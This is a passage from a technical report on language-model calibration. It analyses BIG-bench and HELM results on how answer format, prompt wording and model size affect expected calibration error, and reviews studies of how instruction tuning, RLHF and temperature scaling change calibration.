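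| First option | choice: Barack Obama | (A) Barack Obama |
| Second option | choice: George Washington | (B) George Washington |
| Third option | choice: Michael Jackson | (C) Michael Jackson |
| Last line | Answer: | Answer: |
| Correct reply | George Washington | (B) |

Both prompts list the options, but the default format requires the model to write out the whole answer. In the copy of BIG-bench on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, the correct reply to one item about films is "harry potter", not a letter.

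Kadavath and colleagues found poorer calibration with the default format than with the lettered one on the same models and tasks, so the format must account for the difference. They experimented with formats because DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) had reported that Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was well calibrated on MMLU with the lettered format.

### Why writing out the answer affects calibration

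A model that writes out its answer can usually phrase it in several ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model is more likely to write "bathtub". Any probability that goes to "bathtub" is lost to "whirlpool bath", even though the two answers mean much the same thing. Similarly, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" first if the right option reads "U.S. of A."

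Holtzman and colleagues studied prompts that don't show the options. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls this cloze scoring and notes that it is still common. BIG-bench's default format should have less of this problem because it lists the options, which shows the model which wording to use. But the model can still give some probability to "Washington", "President Washington" or a full sentence.

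Rescaling the probabilities of the listed options corrects the problem only if every option loses the same share of its probability to other wordings. Suppose that, counting all possible wordings, a model gives Washington 90%, Obama 6% and Jackson 4%. The exact text "George Washington" gets only 40% of Washington's probability, while the other two listed names get 90% of theirs. The three listed texts then have probabilities of 36%, 5.4% and 3.6%, and rescaling gives George Washington 80%, which is lower than the original 90% only because of the wording. If the 40% and 90% were swapped, so that the wrong options lost more, the result would be 95%.

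The format can therefore change calibration without changing accuracy. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that other wordings cannot change the chosen answer if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.65 and 0.15, and other wordings of the same two answers have the remaining 0.20. The gap is 0.50, so the first option is chosen however the 0.20 is divided. But the total probability of the first answer could be anything from 0.65 to 0.85, while rescaling the two options' probabilities to sum to 1 always gives 0.81.

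Scores are also biased towards shorter options when the options have different numbers of tokens, as EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains. Correcting for length can change which option scores highest. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.6 for each token has a total probability of 0.36, slightly more than the 0.343 of a three-token answer with 0.7 for each. The geometric mean per token favours the longer answer, 0.7 to 0.6. Two researchers who use different scoring methods could therefore report different answers from the same model, as well as different levels of confidence.

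Having the model answer with a letter avoids most of these problems. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) identifies another advantage over cloze scoring. Cloze scores can mix how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as ordinary language, so an option that is a common phrase may score high whatever the question is.

### Whether the format can affect the size trend

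Holtzman and colleagues' results suggest that the format can harm models of some sizes more than others, so it could change the trend in ECE as well as raise ECE overall. They corrected for common wordings by dividing each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". The table shows how this changed the accuracy of four GPT-3 models on CommonsenseQA.

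| GPT-3 model | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | 33.2% | 44.7% | 11.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 40.0% | 50.3% | 10.3 |
| 13 billion | 48.8% | 58.5% | 9.7 |
| 175 billion | 61.0% | 66.7% | 5.7 |

The smallest model gained twice as much from the correction as the largest, so part of the largest model's lead in the uncorrected scores came from handling the format better. But on OpenBookQA, all four models gained between 22 and 26 points, and on some other tests the correction lowered accuracy.

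These figures are for accuracy, but the same thing could happen to calibration. A small model that relies mostly on the wording of the options might assign 70% probability to a familiar phrase on a four-option question and be right only 25% of the time, for an ECE of 0.45. A larger model that relies more on the question would have a lower ECE, even if it were no better at estimating how likely it was to be right. ECE could therefore fall more steeply with size in BIG-bench's default format than with lettered options. The format cannot explain the whole trend, however, because ECE also fell with size in Anthropic's lettered tests.

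The number of options can also affect small and large models differently. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) gave models the same factual questions with different numbers of wrong answers. Adding wrong answers considerably reduced the calibration error in models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. In the 4 billion parameter version of Qwen3.5, it increased the error at first because accuracy fell faster than confidence. The error then levelled off after 15 to 20 options. A comparison between a small and a larger model could therefore give different results with four options than with twenty. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that calibration error depended on both model size and question structure, and that smaller models gained disproportionately from seeing answer choices.

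BIG-bench is good evidence that the direction of Anthropic's trend holds beyond its own models, since ECE also fell with size in other companies' models, most clearly Google's. It is much weaker evidence of how well calibrated large models are. Srivastava and colleagues called calibration poor and Kadavath and colleagues called it good, but they tested different models with different prompts, and changing the prompt alone made Anthropic's models look worse calibrated. Comparing the level of calibration between developers requires giving all the models the same questions in the same format.

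## HELM's 2022 scores for models from twelve organisations

Later in 2022, researchers at Stanford University gave models from twelve organisations the same questions with the same prompts, using HELM, a benchmark described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. Until then, developers had tested their models on such different questions that direct comparison was often impossible. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and Anthropic's 52 billion parameter model, for example, had no tests in common. Earlier work had tested each model on an average of 17.9% of HELM's core tasks, and the Stanford team raised this to 96%.

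HELM measures calibration alongside accuracy and five other properties, such as toxicity and efficiency. It covers many more developers than BIG-bench, but its published analysis doesn't test whether calibration improves with size.

### Models and prompts

The 30 models belong to 16 families and range from 350 million to 530 billion parameters. They include OpenAI's GPT-3, Meta's OPT, several models from the company Cohere, and BLOOM, from the BigScience research project. The team had no access to PaLM or Gopher, and it tested Google's T5 and UL2 rather than the BIG-G models from BIG-bench. GPT-3 is the main overlap between the two benchmarks, so HELM mostly adds evidence about models that BIG-bench did not test.

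Most of the 30 are base models, but some are tuned. The tuned models include OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the most accurate overall, and Anthropic's 52B model, which was trained with RLHF, unlike the base models that Kadavath and colleagues tested. Comparing all of HELM's models therefore mixes the effects of size, developer and tuning.

HELM measures calibration in 14 of its 16 core tasks, which it calls scenarios. The other two involve summarising news articles. Some of the 14 are multiple-choice tests, such as MMLU. In others, the model answers questions about a passage, decides whether a film review is positive (IMDB) or judges whether an online comment is toxic (CivilComments).

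Prompts normally contained five solved examples, or fewer if five did not fit. The examples came from training data, whereas Anthropic's had come from the test sets. Every question in a run had the same examples. The Stanford team used up to 1,000 test questions per scenario and ran each scenario three times, with different examples each time.

The choice of examples usually had little effect on accuracy. For 24 of the 28 models, the typical gap between the best and worst runs was under 3 percentage points. But in one scenario, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, the typical gap was about 17 points. The largest GPT-3 model scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 there with the three sets of examples, so a single run could have been misleading.

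### How HELM measured confidence

Appendix C.2 of the HELM paper treats each question as a choice among a fixed set of classes whose probabilities sum to 1, and takes the highest probability as the model's confidence. To calculate ECE, HELM sorted the answers by confidence into ten bins with equal numbers of answers. With 1,000 questions, each bin holds 100 answers, so chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model with 70% accuracy an ECE of just under 0.04.

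The appendix's formula for real test data omits the absolute value of the gap in each bin, apparently by mistake, since the general definition includes it. The published results cannot have come from the formula as printed, which subtracts accuracy from confidence. With that formula, a model with 81.5% accuracy could have an ECE of at most 0.185, but the paper reports 0.286 for such a model.

The definition is easy to apply to multiple-choice questions, where the model replies with a single letter and the classes are the letters in the prompt. It is harder when the model writes its answer freely, as in NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, because there is no fixed list of possible answers. The appendix gives no separate method for this case. The obvious measure of confidence is the probability of the whole reply, but this falls as the reply gets longer.

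HELM also scores free-text answers by how many words they share with the correct one, so an answer can be partly right. ECE normally needs each answer to be right or wrong, and the appendix doesn't explain how to handle partial credit. This makes an ECE for NarrativeQA harder to interpret than one for MMLU.

Similar problems can arise when the model has to write a label. Given a film review, a model might assign a probability of 0.57 to "Positive", 0.03 to "Negative" and 0.40 to all other text. Rescaling the two label probabilities to sum to 1, as the appendix's definition requires, gives a confidence of 0.95, while using the original probability of "Positive" gives 0.57.

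HELM also reports each model's accuracy on the 10% of its answers with the highest confidence scores. Like AUROC, this depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. HELM notes that many models assign lower confidence to their answers on harder questions, even when the probabilities are wrong.

### Accuracy and calibration error

The relation between accuracy and calibration varied by scenario, and it reversed between OpenBookQA and HellaSwag, which HELM classes as tests of common sense. OpenBookQA consists of multiple-choice science questions, while HellaSwag involves choosing which of four endings best continues a short text. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, with a correlation above 0.8, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, where the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was above 0.85.

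Whether the models are overconfident or underconfident probably explains much of this difference. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* doesn't list average confidences, but its accuracy and ECE figures give a partial answer. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence can add no more to a model's ECE than its error rate. If a model is right 95% of the time, overconfidence can add at most 0.05, which happens when the model gives every answer a confidence of 1. Any ECE above that must come from underconfidence. The last column of the table applies this rule to some of HELM's results.

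| Scenario | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Minimum due to underconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | text-davinci-002 | 81.5% | 0.286 | 0.10 |
| HellaSwag | Cohere xlarge (52.4 billion parameters) | 81.1% | 0.341 | 0.15 |
| IMDB | GLM (130 billion) | 95.5% | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| IMDB | BLOOM (176 billion) | about 95% | 0.353 | 0.30 |
| IMDB | YaLM (100 billion) | 83.6% | 0.418 | 0.25 |
| RAFT (sorting texts into categories) | GPT-J (6 billion) | at least 78% | 0.457 | 0.23 |

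BLOOM is the clearest case because it classified about 95% of the film reviews correctly, so nearly all of its calibration error must come from having too little confidence in correct answers.

Underconfidence could also produce the pattern on HellaSwag. If every model had a confidence of about 0.5 in its answers, a model with 60% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.10, and one with 80% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.30. The more accurate model would be worse calibrated because its confidence had not risen with its accuracy. If text-davinci-002 and Cohere xlarge were underconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 0.53 and 0.47 respectively.

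How the endings are scored could keep confidence this low. HellaSwag's endings are phrases or sentences, not single letters. Suppose two endings have 20 tokens each, with average (geometric mean) token probabilities of 0.40 and 0.36. Comparing the probabilities of the full endings gives the first a confidence of 0.89. Comparing the averages, a common way to correct for length, gives it only 0.53. Both methods rank the endings the same way, but the second makes an accurate model look much less confident.

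For overconfident models, higher accuracy at the same confidence lowers ECE. This may explain why more accurate models clearly had lower calibration error on CivilComments. Most models were right just over half the time on this two-way choice, and the most accurate, text-davinci-002, reached 66.8%. All were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of at least 0.40.

The same gain in accuracy can raise or lower ECE, depending on whether the models were underconfident or overconfident, so HELM's correlations don't show whether accurate models are better at judging their own answers. The correlations do show that a model's calibration on one task is a poor guide to its calibration on another. For example, Cohere xlarge had an ECE of 0.341 on HellaSwag but 0.06 on NarrativeQA.

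### What HELM found about size

The Stanford team analysed the effect of size on accuracy, not on calibration. They compared every pair of models on every core scenario and counted how often each model won. Larger models always won more often than smaller ones in the same family, but size predicted accuracy poorly across families in every scenario.

The largest model, TNLG v2 from Microsoft and NVIDIA, has 530 billion parameters and came second in accuracy. Anthropic's model came third with about a tenth as many parameters. YaLM, from the Russian company Yandex, won fewer than a quarter of its comparisons despite having 100 billion parameters, perhaps because much of its training text was Russian. But size still mattered, as the ten models that won clearly more than half of their comparisons all had more than 50 billion parameters.

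On HellaSwag, more accurate models had higher calibration error, but this correlation pools models from different developers and may not hold within any one family. So although larger models were more accurate, the correlation doesn't show that they were worse calibrated. Testing whether they were requires the ECE of each model in a family.

Few of HELM's families are suitable for such a test. Nine of the 16 contain only one model. OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of its tuned text models or of one of its two code models, and the probabilities from AI21 Labs' models were faulty. This leaves four families:

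| Family | Developer | Sizes (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 175 billion |
| Cohere | Cohere | 410 million, 6.1 billion, 13.1 billion, 52.4 billion |
| OPT | Meta | 66 billion, 175 billion |
| TNLG v2 | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 6.7 billion, 530 billion |

The OPT models are a weak test because the larger is less than three times the size of the smaller. The larger TNLG model is nearly 80 times the size of the smaller, but two models are too few to show whether a trend is steady.

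HELM's website gives scores for individual models. The next table shows the Cohere family's results on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about short passages. The last column gives the lowest and highest ECE from the three sets of examples.

| Cohere model, mid-2022 | Accuracy | Average ECE | Range of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 45.7% | 0.095 | 0.072–0.124 |
| 6.1 billion | 65.9% | 0.082 | 0.069–0.093 |
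| 13.1 billion | 72.5% | 0.088 | 0.066–0.106 |
| 52.4 billion | 71.8% | 0.040 | 0.037–0.043 |

The three smaller models had similar ECEs, with overlapping ranges. The smallest did worse than random guessing, so its ECE means little. The largest model had less than half the ECE of the others, and its worst run was better than every run of the smaller models. Its ECE of 0.040 is about as low as this test could be expected to show, given the effect of chance.

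Higher accuracy cannot explain that last improvement, because the 52.4 billion parameter model was slightly less accurate than the 13.1 billion parameter one, yet its ECE was 0.048 lower. This comparison avoids the main difficulty in interpreting Anthropic's results, where accuracy and calibration improved together, but it involves only two models and one test.

ECE also fell with size in later Cohere models. In the November 2022 versions, ECE on BoolQ fell from 0.095 with 6.1 billion parameters to 0.051 with 52.4 billion. In the trial version of Command, Cohere's instruction-tuned series, it fell from 0.059 to 0.023 between the same two sizes. Accuracy rose by about 6 points in both cases, which could explain some of the drop in ECE.

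The trend does not appear in every family. HELM later added Aleph Alpha's Luminous models. On BoolQ, their ECE rose from 0.066 with 13 billion parameters to 0.129 with 30 billion, then fell to 0.083 with 70 billion. Accuracy rose at each step, from 71.9% to 76.7% to 77.5%. The 30-billion model's lowest ECE in any run was higher than the 13-billion model's highest, so the choice of examples is unlikely to explain the rise.

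Differences between developers were larger than either of these trends. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, had an ECE of 0.209 on BoolQ, five times that of Cohere's 52.4 billion parameter model, although their accuracies were within 2 points of each other. EleutherAI's GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had an ECE of 0.062, compared with 0.195 for its 20 billion parameter GPT-NeoX, but HELM treats them as separate families because they differ in more than size.

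Some of these gaps may come from differences in reply length. BLOOM generated five tokens for each yes/no question, while Cohere's models generated about one. If the confidence score covers every token in the reply, the extra tokens would lower BLOOM's score whatever probability it gave to "yes" or "no". GPT-J also generated five tokens and still had a low ECE, so length cannot explain everything. Comparisons within a family are safer here too, because all four Cohere models gave equally short replies.

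### Showing the options together or separately

The Stanford team used the same prompts for every model to make the comparison fair. They then tested six models on four multiple-choice scenarios to see how much the results depended on the prompt.

HELM's joint method is the lettered format that Kadavath and colleagues used. In the separate method, the researchers put each option after the question in its own prompt and choose the option with the most probable text. A variant adjusts for how probable each option's text is without the question, much like the correction that Holtzman and colleagues applied. HELM calls this variant "separate-calibrated", where "calibrated" refers to the correction, not to agreement between confidence and accuracy.

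The table shows how much accuracy depended on the method.

| Scenario and model | Separate | Separate, corrected | Joint (lettered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, OPT (175 billion parameters) | 79.1% | 54.8% | 30.2% |
| OpenBookQA, OPT (175 billion) | 44.6% | 58.6% | 30.9% |
| OpenBookQA, Anthropic (52 billion) | 44.4% | 55.8% | 69.6% |

On HellaSwag, OPT was one of the most accurate models with the separate method but close to chance with the joint one. All six models had their highest accuracy and lowest calibration error with the separate method, and their lowest accuracy and highest error with the joint one. This is to be expected because HellaSwag asks how a text continues, which is what a base model learns to predict, and the joint method also requires the model to connect each ending to a letter. The number of examples may also have contributed, since the separate prompts for OPT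 contained no solved examples and the joint prompts contained five.

Switching OPT to the separate method improved both its accuracy and its calibration. This is compatible with the earlier result, in which higher accuracy went with higher calibration error on HellaSwag, because that result compares different models rather than different methods on the same model. Among models that all use the separate method, the more accurate ones can still be more underconfident.

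On OpenBookQA, the best method depended on the model. OPT and Anthropic's model were within 3 points of each other with either separate method, but Anthropic's model scored almost 39 points higher with the joint method. With each model's best method, the gap was 11 points. The best method also depended on the model on TruthfulQA and MMLU, where the joint method was the best of the three for Anthropic's model and generally the worst for the other five.

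*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* describes this as a problem with using standard prompts at all. Giving every model the same prompt treats them equally in one sense, but it can favour models that happen to handle that prompt well.

The problem also affects calibration scores. OPT did little better than guessing on OpenBookQA with the joint method, so its ECE there would not show how well calibrated it would be in a format where it answered more accurately.

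This also limits how far Anthropic's 2022 results extend to other developers' models. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration with lettered options in base models of up to 52 billion parameters. OPT, also a base model and more than three times as large, could barely use the format, so size alone was not enough. The Anthropic model in HELM was tuned, which can change a model's probabilities as well as its answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether tuning or earlier training caused the difference.

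Smaller changes to the wording of a prompt could also have large effects. One version gave Anthropic's model an accuracy of 67.3% on the questions about Wikipedia passages but cut BLOOM's from around 60% to 8.5%. No single wording was best for all the models. HELM reports this comparison in accuracy, but a drop that large would raise BLOOM's ECE considerably unless its confidence also fell.

### Missing and faulty probabilities

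Calibration results for some scenarios omit some of the 30 models. HellaSwag requires the probability a model assigns to text that the researchers supply, not just to its own reply, and the team couldn't get these probabilities for T5, T0++, UL2, GLM or YaLM. GLM and YaLM do have calibration scores on the IMDB film reviews, where the model writes the label itself, so the HellaSwag correlation covers a different set of models from the IMDB results.

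The probabilities from AI21 Labs' three J1 models had a more serious fault, because they were wrong when the model was set to always choose its most probable token, which is how HELM usually obtained answers. The paper says it leaves out AI21's calibration results for this reason, but it later reports that all three J1 models were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of roughly 0.5 or more on TruthfulQA and four sets of questions with free answers. A separate technical problem was also supposed to have prevented any results for two of the models on one of those sets.

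The J1 figures are therefore not evidence about the models' calibration. The website also lists ECE for J1 on BoolQ, where it rises from 0.106 with 7.5 billion parameters to 0.154 with 17 billion and 0.215 with 178 billion. If the probabilities were valid, this would be a clear case of calibration getting worse with size, but the rise could come from the fault. The paper doesn't specify whether its correlations between accuracy and calibration include the J1 models.

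Without AI21's models and the five that lacked probabilities, the HellaSwag comparison covers at most 20 of the 28 text models. Several of these come from the same families, so they are not all independent tests of the relation between accuracy and calibration.

### Calibration in later versions of HELM

The Stanford team planned to keep adding models and scenarios to HELM, which could have provided a long record of calibration under the same conditions. It is unclear how long the project kept measuring calibration. Result files hosted by Stanford NLP include calibration tables dated 9 January 2024, but the accuracy table for the core scenarios is dated 14 February, so at least one accuracy update did not include calibration.

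Later leaderboards focused on measures other than calibration. In December 2025, for example, Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, summarised the results of its Arabic leaderboard by mean score across the tests. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, the project entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Existing results remain public, but Stanford no longer plans to add evaluations to the official leaderboards.

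## What instruction tuning and RLHF did to calibration in studies of 2022 and 2023

HELM tested a mix of base and tuned models, so its results don't show how much tuning itself changes calibration. Three other studies from 2022 and 2023 compared models before and after tuning. All three found that tuned models could be much worse calibrated than their base models, but they attribute this to different stages of tuning.

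### Why base models tend to be calibrated

During training, a base model receives a penalty of −log p for each token, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that 70% of texts with a certain beginning continue with "yes" and 30% with "no", and that the model can't tell which kind it is reading. If it gives "yes" a probability of q, its average penalty is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

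With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.61 at 0.7, 0.76 at 0.9 and 1.39 at 0.99. It is lowest at exactly 0.7, the true frequency, and rises sharply with overconfidence. Statisticians call a score proper if the true frequency gets the lowest penalty, and the Brier score is also proper.

This training calibrates a model's predictions about what text comes next, not about what is true. On a multiple-choice exam, the likely next text is usually also the true answer, because the letter that follows "Answer:" is usually correct. The argument also assumes that the model keeps training on new text, whereas the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied were trained repeatedly on the same images.

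### How RLHF concentrates probability on one answer

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already had instruction tuning. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each response a score r. The standard assumption is that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability

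exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

The developer then trains the language model to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the responses that π produces. It is zero if the two models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The number β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

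Without the penalty, training would not reward the model for dividing its probability between responses. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses preferred by 51% and 49% of people. The first has only a slightly higher reward, but the model gets the most reward by choosing it every time.

With the penalty, the best solution is

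π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

In the 51% to 49% example, the rewards differ by 0.04. If the starting model gives each response 50%, the tuned model gives the first one 51% when β is 1, 60% when β is 0.1 and 98% when β is 0.01.

The same thing can happen with factual questions. Suppose a calibrated model assigns 70% probability to answer A and 30% to answer B on a group of questions it can't tell apart. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the model samples its answers at those probabilities, it earns 0.58 on average (0.7² + 0.3²), but if it always answers A, it earns 0.70. With β at 0.1, the formula makes the model give A 99% of the time, but A is still right only 70% of the time, so the ECE rises from zero to 0.29.

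Whether reinforcement learning makes a model overconfident depends on what the reward measures. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was overconfident after training with a reward for correctness alone, but well calibrated after training with a reward based on the Brier score.

### Two explanations from 2025

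Reward models may also favour confident responses directly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of better and worse responses from a public reward-model test and added a stated confidence score to each. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores from 0 to 3. The first two columns of figures show how often a reward model preferred the high score when the responses were otherwise identical. The last two show how often it preferred the better response.

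| Reward model | High score preferred, better response | High score preferred, worse response | Better response preferred, no scores | Better response preferred, low score on better and high on worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 97% | 87% | 92% | 41% |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 97% | 94% | 83% | 48% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 60% | 59% | 75% | 64% |

The paper's preprint, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), reports a bias towards high confidence in every reward model tested, to varying degrees. The bias is much weaker in the last model, which was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the trained model's probabilities imply a reward for each response.

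Leng and colleagues then retrained reward models to give higher scores to high confidence on better responses and to low confidence on worse ones. They used these reward models in RLHF on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and tested the resulting models on six datasets with two styles of prompt. In all 24 comparisons, ECE was lower than with the ordinary reward model and the same training prompts. This is good evidence that the reward model affects stated confidence, but only indirect evidence about output probabilities, which the study did not measure.

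The other explanation is preference collapse, in which a tuned model gives almost no probability to the less favoured response. The 2024 paper by Xiao and colleagues shows that the penalty can contribute to this. When β is 1, RLHF multiplies the starting model's odds by those of the reward model. If the starting model gives one of two responses a probability of 90% and 60% of people prefer that response, the tuned model gives it 93%. If the starting model gives it 99% and people are evenly divided, the tuned model still gives it 99%.

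Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that this habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the tuned model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. This fits the overconfidence they measured, but they did not test the link separately. The 2024 paper also suggests that the starting model's lopsided preferences may come from differences in response length, since longer responses have much lower probabilities. Single-letter answers don't differ in length, so the collapse on multiple-choice questions may have a different cause, such as the pursuit of reward in the 70% example above.

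### Anthropic's temperature correction

Anthropic's 2022 study was mostly about base models, but Kadavath and colleagues also ran what they call "a quick experiment" on Anthropic models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These models looked very badly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues were not surprised, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on the behaviour that earns the most reward.

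They then applied temperature scaling, with a temperature of 2.5. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/2.5, or 0.4, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02:

- 0.94 to the power 0.4 is 0.976, and 0.02 to the power 0.4 is 0.209.
- The four results sum to 0.976 + 3 × 0.209 = 1.603.
- Dividing by this sum gives about 0.61 for the first option and 0.13 for each of the others.

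The correction reduces the first option from 47 times as probable as each of the others to 4.7 times as probable. The options keep the same ranking, so accuracy does not change. If the model is right on 61% of such questions, its confidence was 0.33 too high before the correction and is about right afterwards.

A single temperature largely corrected calibration on three different evaluations, whereas temperatures chosen separately for each one could have hidden large differences between them. This result suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated the models' existing preferences without destroying the information in them.

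The formula for RLHF shows when this would happen. If r/β equals 1.5 × log π_ref, so that the reward rises with the starting model's log probability, the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to π_ref to the power 2.5, and a temperature of 2.5 restores the original probabilities exactly. But if the reward is higher for something unrelated to those probabilities, such as a particular letter, no temperature can undo the change.

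Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. They show their results only in charts, without ECE values. Tests of later models give the warning some support. Xiao and colleagues chose a temperature for each of four tuned models, using questions from MMLU, a medical exam and OpenBookQA. They then measured ECE on new questions from the same three sources and on ARC-Challenge, a separate set of science questions.

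| Tuned model | Mixed questions, before | Mixed questions, after | ARC-Challenge, before | ARC-Challenge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.068 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.116 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.099 |

Adjusting the temperature always helped, but on ARC-Challenge it removed only an eighth of OLMo's calibration error and a quarter of Mistral's. Further training worked better on the mixed questions. Xiao and colleagues trained the models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct letter. Base models are trained with the same kind of penalty. ECE fell to between 0.024 and 0.065, and accuracy rose slightly. This fits the idea that calibration depends on what the training rewards.

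However, Xiao and colleagues chose these four models partly because they were poorly calibrated, and left out Meta's own tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which was reasonably well calibrated in their tests. Their results therefore show how bad the problem can be, but can't be used to estimate how common it is among tuned models.

Temperature scaling also can't correct a confidence of exactly 1, because the other options have no probability to raise. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%.

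### GPT-4 before and after tuning

The best-known figures come from two calibration charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which cover a subset of MMLU. ECE rose from 0.007 for the base version of GPT-4 to 0.074 after tuning. The second chart is labelled "ppo", for proximal policy optimisation, the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers most often used for RLHF at the time.

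The charts treat the probabilities of A, B, C and D as four separate predictions for each question. If OpenAI calculated ECE the same way, the values are lower than they would be for the top answer alone. With four options, an overconfident model's ECE is about twice as high when only the top answer is counted, so the tuned GPT-4 would have an ECE of about 0.15 on its top answers. That is within the range that Xiao and colleagues found before correction.

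The change is large, and differences in size or developer can't explain it because both versions are of the same model. But the result comes from only one model, and the report doesn't give the number of questions in the subset. The comparison also includes everything OpenAI did between the two versions, so it can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of any earlier instruction tuning.

Tuning that worsened calibration could still improve accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5, while the tuned version was much more accurate.

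### Size and training time in base models

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, examined how model size and tuning affect calibration. To study size, they used Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia suits this question because all eight models were trained on the same text in the same order.

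The study used three tasks. In the first, the models predicted a randomly chosen token in ordinary text. In the second, they produced the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, which tests factual knowledge. Each of these tasks had 100,000 samples, so chance had little effect on ECE. The third task was MMLU with five solved examples. Zhu and colleagues computed ECE with ten bins of equal width.

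Larger models were generally better calibrated, but the size of the effect depended on the task:

- On ordinary text, every model had an ECE below 0.1, and size made little difference.
- On factual names, both accuracy and calibration improved clearly with size.
- On MMLU, ECE fell at every step up in size, although all eight models were only slightly more accurate than guessing.

The MMLU result is unusual in that ECE fell because the larger models were less confident, not because they were more accurate. Suppose two models are both right 26% of the time, one with an average confidence of 0.40 and the other with 0.30. If both are overconfident at every confidence level, their ECEs are 0.14 and 0.04. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models were more aware of their limits. But a model can also get a lower ECE by giving all four letters similar probabilities on every question, even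 if its confidence doesn't indicate which questions it will answer correctly.

They also tracked the 1.4-billion-parameter model during training. On ordinary text, ECE soon settled at a low level while accuracy kept rising, so a model can be well calibrated long before it is fully trained. On MMLU, ECE mostly fell but rose again at the final checkpoint, while accuracy hardly changed.

The size trend also appeared in three of the four other families they tested. ECE fell with each increase in model size in OPT, Llama 2 and the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5. The first LLaMA family had exceptions, as it did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

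### What instruction tuning and RLHF added

To study tuning, Zhu and colleagues started from the 7 billion parameter LLaMA base model and used two instruction sets, Alpaca and OpenAssistant. An OpenAI model generated the examples in Alpaca, and volunteers wrote those in OpenAssistant. The researchers cut the sets to the same size and trained on each for three epochs, or passes through the data. They either adjusted all the model's parameters or used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones.

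Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse. Fine-tuning all the parameters on Alpaca did the most harm, and using OpenAssistant instead did less. With LoRA, expected calibration error (ECE) often changed by only about 0.001 as training continued. On MMLU, one epoch of training on OpenAssistant improved calibration over the base model, but ECE rose quickly in later epochs. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so it can't account for these changes.

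The harm to calibration probably came from the data, since instruction tuning normally uses the same proper score, the −log p penalty, as base training. A base model is trained on a vast range of text, whereas these models were trained three times on a small set of examples, which may have made them overconfident in the same way as Guo and colleagues' image classifiers. Zhu and colleagues found that Alpaca's responses were more alike than OpenAssistant's, and suspect that this lack of variety made the harm worse.

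They then trained the Alpaca model with RLHF for three more epochs. ECE did not rise significantly on any of the tasks. They conclude that RLHF may do no further harm to the calibration of a model that has already had instruction tuning.

### Which stage does the harm

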